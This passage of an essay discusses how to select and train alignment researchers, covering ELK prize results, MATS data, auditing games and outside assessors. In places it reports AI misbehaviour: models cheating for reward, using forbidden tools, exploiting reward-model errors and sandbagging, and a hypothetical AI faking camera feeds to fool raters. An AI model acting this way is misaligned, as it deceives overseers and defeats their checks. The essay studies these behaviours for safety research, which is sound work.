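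A training process can also exploit a flaw without being an enemy, because it reinforces whatever raises the AI's score. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay on Schneier's blog, notes that some models learn that cheating is a way to win. It also mentions a study in which AIs under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. Neither case required a human attacker, so developers would have benefited from asking beforehand how a system might cheat. But researchers can also learn about cheating by measuring it, as Pope's supporters would expect.

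The 99% figure is also less reassuring when developers train many AIs. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 1% chance of turning out badly, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. How serious that is depends on how much harm one bad AI can do among 99 good ones, and on whether anyone can tell which one is bad.

### Counting the false alarms

More recent critics object to the quality of the evidence for disaster. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote a book arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables and analogies. They are not neutral, since their own critics have accused them of doing work that will destroy the world. But their objection matters for selecting researchers, because a talent for imagining disasters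 is useful only if some of the disasters are realistic.

Computer security has the same problem, according to the pseudonymous writer lc in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. Nobody notices when a large company isn't attacked. People remember warnings that came true and forget the others within a few years. A security researcher who wants a reputation for foresight should therefore list everything that could go wrong. Warnings also raise demand for security researchers, and people who choose the field tend to already believe that security is a big problem.

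Beginners make this worse because they can easily invent attacks that almost work. Such attacks often fail because a competent defender expected them. lc gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a weakness in memory chips. lc says such attacks usually fail in practice because of small details that engineers at cloud computing companies chose with attackers in mind. lc compares people who worry about these attacks to chess players who lose because they defend against threats that aren't on the board.

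Suppose ten of 100 safety plans have a fatal flaw. One reviewer objects to all 100 and catches all ten, while another objects to 12 and catches eight. An employer who counts only the flaws caught will prefer the first reviewer, even though objecting to every plan doesn't distinguish the flawed plans from the sound ones.

The remedy in lc's title is a rude hacker slogan that tells people to produce a proof of concept or go away. lc imagines a partygoer in the 1980s warning a programmer that overlong messages could corrupt a program's memory. If the two only talk about it, they agree on a defence against an attack that can't happen. If the programmer demands a demonstration, the warning becomes more accurate, because the partygoer spends eight weeks working on one, learns that the original idea was wrong, and comes back with a working attack that is worse than the one first described.

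Alignment researchers can't always meet this standard. A later reviewer of lc's post remarks that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence. The reviewer suggests that people without a demonstration should admit they are unsure, but also thinks a growing emphasis on demonstrations has improved the field. Employers could apply the same standard by asking candidates which of their warnings they demonstrated and which turned out to be wrong.

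### What selection would require

Even if the field needs people with the security mindset, it has to find them. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to become alignment researchers, that 2% of them have the mindset, and that a test passes 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. These numbers are invented, and the test is probably better than any existing test of unprompted noticing.

| | Have the trait | Lack it | Total |
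| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Pass the test | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Fail the test | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 16 of the 114 people who pass, or about 14%, have the trait. This is seven times the share among the applicants, but if an employer hired everyone who passed, about six out of seven hires would still lack the trait.

If the test caught all 20 applicants who have the trait, their share of those who pass would rise only to 17%. Cutting the rate at which the test passes people without the trait from 10% to 1% would raise that share to 62%. An employer should therefore care most about this rate, and measuring it requires first knowing who lacks the trait.

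A second test with the same error rates would leave about 13 people with the trait and 10 without it, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because if both tests ask candidates to find flaws, people who are good at finding flaws when asked but rarely notice them otherwise will pass both.

Selection gets harder as the trait gets rarer. If 20% of applicants had it, two-thirds of those who passed would have it, but if only one in 500 applicants did, fewer than one in 60 of those who passed would. People who think the mindset is extremely rare have the most reason to want selection, but they should also expect it to work worst.

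Training doesn't have to be very effective to match a test like this. If a course took applicants at random and gave the trait to one in eight of those who lacked it, about 14% of the whole group would have it afterwards, the same share as in the group selected by the test. The test might still be much cheaper, and an employer could use both.

Employers would also have to decide which ability to test. If LessWrong's wiki entry is right that breaking and building take different mindsets, a test based on finding flaws could select excellent critics who never produce a method that works.

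Yudkowsky has slightly more hope for promising large payments to anyone who later turns out to have done good alignment work. Funders would then not have to predict who has the talent, but they would still have to recognise good work, and he doubts they can do that without his help.

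## Attempts to train alignment researchers

People who train alignment researchers, like those who fund them, find it hard to tell good work from bad. A computer security student who thinks a program has a hole can test the idea by writing an exploit, and can usually find out why if it fails. In the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests, software checked every attack.

Many objections to alignment proposals have no such test. Suppose a student argues that a training method will work on current models but fail on a system that understands its developers better than they understand it. Nobody can try the method on a system that doesn't exist yet, so a teacher can only say whether the objection sounds right. Other objections are easier to check. For example, researchers can train a model and see whether it cheats on coding tests. But Yudkowsky worries mainly about systems too dangerous to learn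 from by trial and error.

Practice is much less useful without feedback. A student who wrote a hundred untested objections might only get better at writing objections that teachers find convincing.

### Proposing a scheme, then breaking it

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out a way to make progress without experiments in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment scheme and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He is looking for a scheme that leaves no plausible story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. His simplest example goes like this:

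1. Propose a scheme. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan whose video they would rate highest.
2. Tell a story about how it fails. The AI understands the world better than the raters do, so some plans give it influence in ways they can't see. It could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fiction. Since a fiction can look better than any real outcome, the search for the best-looking video leads to a fake.
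3. Add detail to the story. How does the AI get at the cameras, and why does nobody notice? If the details contradict each other or known facts, drop the story or repair it.
4. If the story holds up, change the scheme. The raters might get AI assistants to point out consequences they missed. Then look for a new way to fail.

Adding detail gives the researcher a little of the feedback that an exploit would provide. Christiano caught a mistake in one of his stories this way. He had imagined an AI that predicted the world by simulating physics in minute detail, but the computer running the simulation is part of the world, and it can't fully simulate itself. He gave up that version, then found that a less detailed simulation led to the same trouble.

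However, a story can be consistent and still never come true, and Christiano's standard for accepting one is low. When Rohin Shah asked in the comments how he decides whether a story is compelling enough, Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible. This standard suits Christiano because he wants a scheme that works in the worst case. It suits a beginner less well, because they would rarely learn that an objection was wrong and could end up like the reviewer who objects to all 100 plans.

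Christiano compares his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They gradually turned these stories into exact definitions of security, which gave later students something to prove. Alignment has no such agreed definition. Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment scheme that withstands every story about how it could fail at 25–50%.

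A researcher who follows Christiano's routine never has to remember to look for flaws, because looking for them is one of the steps. The routine can also lead towards what Coral calls deep security. Christiano says that after searching for a while without finding a failure story, a researcher can start asking why such stories seem impossible, and try to write an argument that there can't be one.

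### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to try the proposing half of this routine on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answers. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, for each strategy ARC had thought of, it could already describe a case in which that strategy would fail.

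ARC's standard example is a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief might steal it and hack the camera so that it still seems to be there. An AI that predicts the camera's images may have information about the theft, so ARC wants to train a second program, the reporter, to report the information the AI has. But training might instead produce an imitator, a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe, which is correct as long as the camera shows what is really there.

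Some contestants proposed rewarding reporters for varied answers. If two videos look identical but the diamond is missing in one case, an honest reporter will give different answers, while an imitator will give the same one twice. ARC's counterexample was an imitator that picks at random among the situations that would fit the video, so its answers also vary but don't depend on whether the diamond is there.

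Others proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal state changes only a little. ARC replied that the AI might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning, so the proposal would penalise the honest reporter.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its ELK contest. Of these, 32 (16%) won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, and the remaining 72% won nothing. The awards totalled $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. In the first round, eight of the 25 contestants won a combined $70,000 (ARC, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*).

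The judges were surprised by the number and quality of the entries. Several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. That is still impressive, since many contestants came up with the same ideas as people who worked on the problem full time. ARC would probably have received far fewer good entries if hardly anyone could do this sort of thinking.

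The contestants chose to enter, though, and the totals don't separate beginners from experienced researchers. ARC also told them what the problem was and which failures to avoid, so the contest measured how well they did when prompted. Because it asked for proposals, it tested their ability to devise solutions more than their ability to find flaws.

ARC's contest gave entrants a rare form of training, an expert's specific reason why their idea would fail. But at an hour per proposal, one expert would need about five working weeks to review 197 proposals. ARC published its counterexamples grouped by family, covering about 90% of the entries, and admitted that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

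### MATS

Most training programmes rely on mentors for feedback. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and what fellows practise depends on their mentor's project. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. An AI model screened applicants and scored their materials, about 600 reached the last stage, and mentors' teams ranked the people they wanted. About 120 applicants, or one in 18, received offers (MATS, 2026).

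MATS selects its applicants so heavily that the success of its alumni is only weak evidence of how well it trains people. Many of them would still have gone on to good jobs if MATS had selected them and given them no training.

Selection isn't very precise either. MATS found that a standard coding test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* checked three cohorts and found almost no correlation between fellows' scores and their mentors' later ratings of them.

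MATS sensibly plans to rely less on the coding test, but the result doesn't show that coding ability is useless. Mentors rated only people who were admitted, and those with low coding scores probably had other strengths that made up for them.

The rest of the application didn't predict mentors' ratings much better. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the available measures together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. These figures overstate the measures' predictive power, because even random numbers would account for some of the variation in groups this small. Chance alone would produce about 9% in the first cohort, which had about five measures and 57 fellows, and roughly 14% and 17% in the later cohorts, which had about nine measures.

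MATS could hardly tell which of its fellows would do best, even though it had data from several cohorts and could compare its choices with how people did. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to select researchers for the security mindset. Applications may still help to rule people out, since mentors almost never chose applicants with very low overall scores at the last stage.

The mentors' ratings don't measure the security mindset either. Mentors scored fellows on knowledge of their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single general impression explained 60–70% of the variation in these scores. A fellow who kept finding flaws in the mentor's project could have scored high or low.

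MATS also tests research taste. About 394 of the 600 finalists took the test in 2026, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Good taste may well include seeing what is wrong with an experiment, but the test measures only how people perform when prompted.

The evidence that MATS improves people is mostly self-reported. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Research or technical skill received 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. A better résumé can get someone a job without making them better at finding flaws. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

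Earlier reports have the same weakness. Only 8% of alumni in a 2024 MATS survey said the programme had made their publication's quality "much higher". In winter 2023–24, former fellows gave current fellows' research plans a median grade of 76 out of 100 (MATS retrospective). Without plans from before the programme for comparison, this score doesn't show how much the fellows had learned.

MATS could learn more by following the applicants who just missed out, about 63 of whom it put on the waiting list in 2026. Since the rankings are noisy, those who never got a place are probably about as able as the last people who did. If the fellows were doing better than them 18 months later, the programme would deserve some credit. To separate skill from the value of having MATS on a résumé, someone would have to give both groups the same flawed research plan and mark their comments without knowing who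 wrote them. With about 60 people in each group, only a fairly large difference could be detected reliably.

### Refine and AFFINE

Refine had a more ambitious goal than MATS. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, ran it from August to October 2022 for people who might develop research agendas radically different from the existing ones. The organiser's review, *What I Learned Running Refine*, reports that none of the five participants met the target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

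Refine looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking, but it advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so its applicants were alike in many ways. The organiser also thought that each participant needed to improve at least one important skill, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of independent research.

Conjecture planned only "some minimal teaching" for Refine, with a lot of feedback on participants' ideas. Looking back, the organiser would have added a tour of existing research, more explicit exercises and an early focus on poking as many holes as possible in models of alignment. Refine didn't prioritise practice at breaking proposals, so it did little to test whether such practice works.

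The programme had only five participants, so it couldn't have tested this well anyway. Even if it had a one in three chance of success with each person, it would produce no successes about 13% of the time. All five said they would highly recommend it, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. But some of the participants had already worked in alignment, and the organiser also mentions negative feedback.

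AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026, had similar aims and produced even less that could be measured. It brought together 30 people, most with a background in science or mathematics, to think about the foundations of alignment. They attended talks and taught each other, often at a whiteboard. The organisers told them not to worry about producing anything, but found that participants didn't believe this and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted.

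Participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. The organisers admit that they can't measure their main goal, getting people to think freely about the whole problem. A participant who had adopted a mistaken theory could give an equally high rating. For future seminars, the organisers plan workshops on skills such as "builder-breaker", which Christiano describes as alternating between proposing a solution and looking for ways it could fail.

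### Puzzles with one attempt

Other teachers get clear feedback by using exercises that aren't about alignment. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has run a workshop in which he rolls a metal ball down a toy-car ramp and off the edge. Participants must place a cup on the floor where the ball will land. They can measure anything they like and test parts of the run, but they get only one full attempt. Wentworth intends this as a small version of the first critical try.

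Suppose the ball drops 30 cm on the ramp and leaves it horizontally, 75 cm above the floor. A participant who remembers school physics might assume that all the energy from the drop goes into forward motion, calculate a speed of 2.4 metres per second, and put the cup 95 cm away. But a solid ball that rolls without slipping has two-sevenths of its kinetic energy in spin, so it leaves the ramp at about 2.05 metres per second and lands 80 cm away, 15 cm short of the cup.

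The participant could correct for the spin and still miss because of friction or bending in the ramp. A better approach is to film the ball at the bottom of the ramp, catch it there, and work out its speed. That measurement already includes the effects of spin, friction and bending, so the participant doesn't have to think of each one. Demski recommends the same improvement when he tells designers to depend on fewer assumptions.

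Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, uses levels from the puzzle game *Baba Is You* as an exercise. Players normally solve these by trial and error, but Arnold asks people to study a level without touching it, write a complete plan and say how confident they are that it will work. He found that people who got stuck often assumed whatever would make their plan succeed. Coral's exercise, in which the learner rewrites hopes as neutral facts, is meant to correct this mistake.

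These exercises can teach people how far to trust their own plans. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten plans should expect about nine to work. If only five do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone whose estimates were accurate would do that badly only about once in 600 times.

The participants chose to attend a workshop, and the exercises measured whether a ball landed in a cup or a plan solved a game level. Neither teacher has shown that the training makes anyone better at alignment research. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most people did not apply a story's solution to a similar problem about a tumour until they were told to use the story, which is a reason to doubt that the skill would transfer without a hint.

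### Models with a planted flaw

Auditing games are closer to actual alignment research. The organisers train an AI model to have a hidden objective, then ask other people to find it. Because the organisers chose the objective, they can score the answers.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. For example, the system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them identified its hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings.

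The fourth team could only talk to the model, while the others also had its training data and internal parameters, so the result shows more about the value of access than about anyone's talent. The players were researchers, not trainees, and each team played only once, so the game couldn't show whether people improve with practice.

A teacher could adapt it, though, by having trainees investigate one model a week, telling them the answer, and giving them a model with a different flaw the next week. If some of the models had no planted flaw, the teacher could count false alarms as well as discoveries. This would give trainees frequent, objective feedback on a problem in alignment, which neither ARC's contest nor MATS offers.

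Later projects have made this more practical. AuditBench, from 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, enough to practise on one a week for a year. Some games are also hard enough to separate good players from average ones. In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, investigators couldn't reliably tell which of five models had been trained to perform worse than they could.

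Organisers of auditing games can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of, so after 20 games trainees might know a lot about the kinds of flaw organisers like to plant but little about those that arise by accident. Trainees also start each game knowing that they should be suspicious. Auditing games look like the best available way to improve how well people find flaws when told to look, but a trainee could become very good at them without acquiring the habit of looking without being told.

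### Giving the job to outsiders

An AI company needs fewer people with a security mindset if it makes looking for flaws somebody's job. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from the inside. This is still a kind of selection, but OpenAI can judge these organisations by their published work, which is easier than judging a stranger's talent.

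Outsiders have no plan of their own to defend and can publish what they find, which gives them more power than the adviser whom Coral expected Mr. Topaz to ignore. Their work has already had some effect. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its model development, which alarmed people in the field.

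Outside assessors need someone to tell them where to look. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. An assessor who sticks to the four areas will miss flaws outside them, as happens with any checklist.

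OpenAI employees may know where else to look. But NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

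Von Arx has a good point. Abraham Vegh found the bank's mistake because he happened to see an odd address in an email. An employee who sees something equally odd may mention it in a message to a colleague without realising that it matters. An assessor who reads that message can follow it up, while one who sees only the documents relevant to an agreed question probably won't hear of it.

### Asking an AI to look

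AI systems could also do some of the breaking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Because these reviews happen at set stages, the company looks for problems even when nobody feels uneasy.

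An AI reviewer is useful mainly because it is so easy to consult. A company can't have a security expert at every meeting, but it could have an AI read every design document and ask how the design might fail. That would partly solve the problem of knowing when to ask, which checklists leave open, because someone would only have to decide once that the AI should read everything.

In 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play the auditing game that Marks and colleagues had designed. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Much stronger models have come out since, and they would probably do far better.

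AFFINE's organisers expect AI to remain better at well-specified problems, where answers are easy to check, than at working out what the right question is. They have an incentive to believe this because they run a seminar that trains people to find the right questions, and AI has often exceeded similar predictions. They also point out that people find it hard to evaluate work they couldn't do themselves. That difficulty remains as AI improves, since a better AI may raise correct objections that nobody at the company can follow.

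Even when people can follow an AI's objections, it takes time to work out which are right. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 design decisions, ten of which have a serious flaw. If it catches nine of those and wrongly objects to 5% of the rest, the company will get about 59 warnings, only nine of them right. That is an excellent result if somebody reads all 59 carefully, because the alternative was to check all 1,000 decisions. The reader doesn't need to notice flaws unprompted, but does need to tell a real flaw from a plausible story, and in alignment there is often no experiment to settle which it is.
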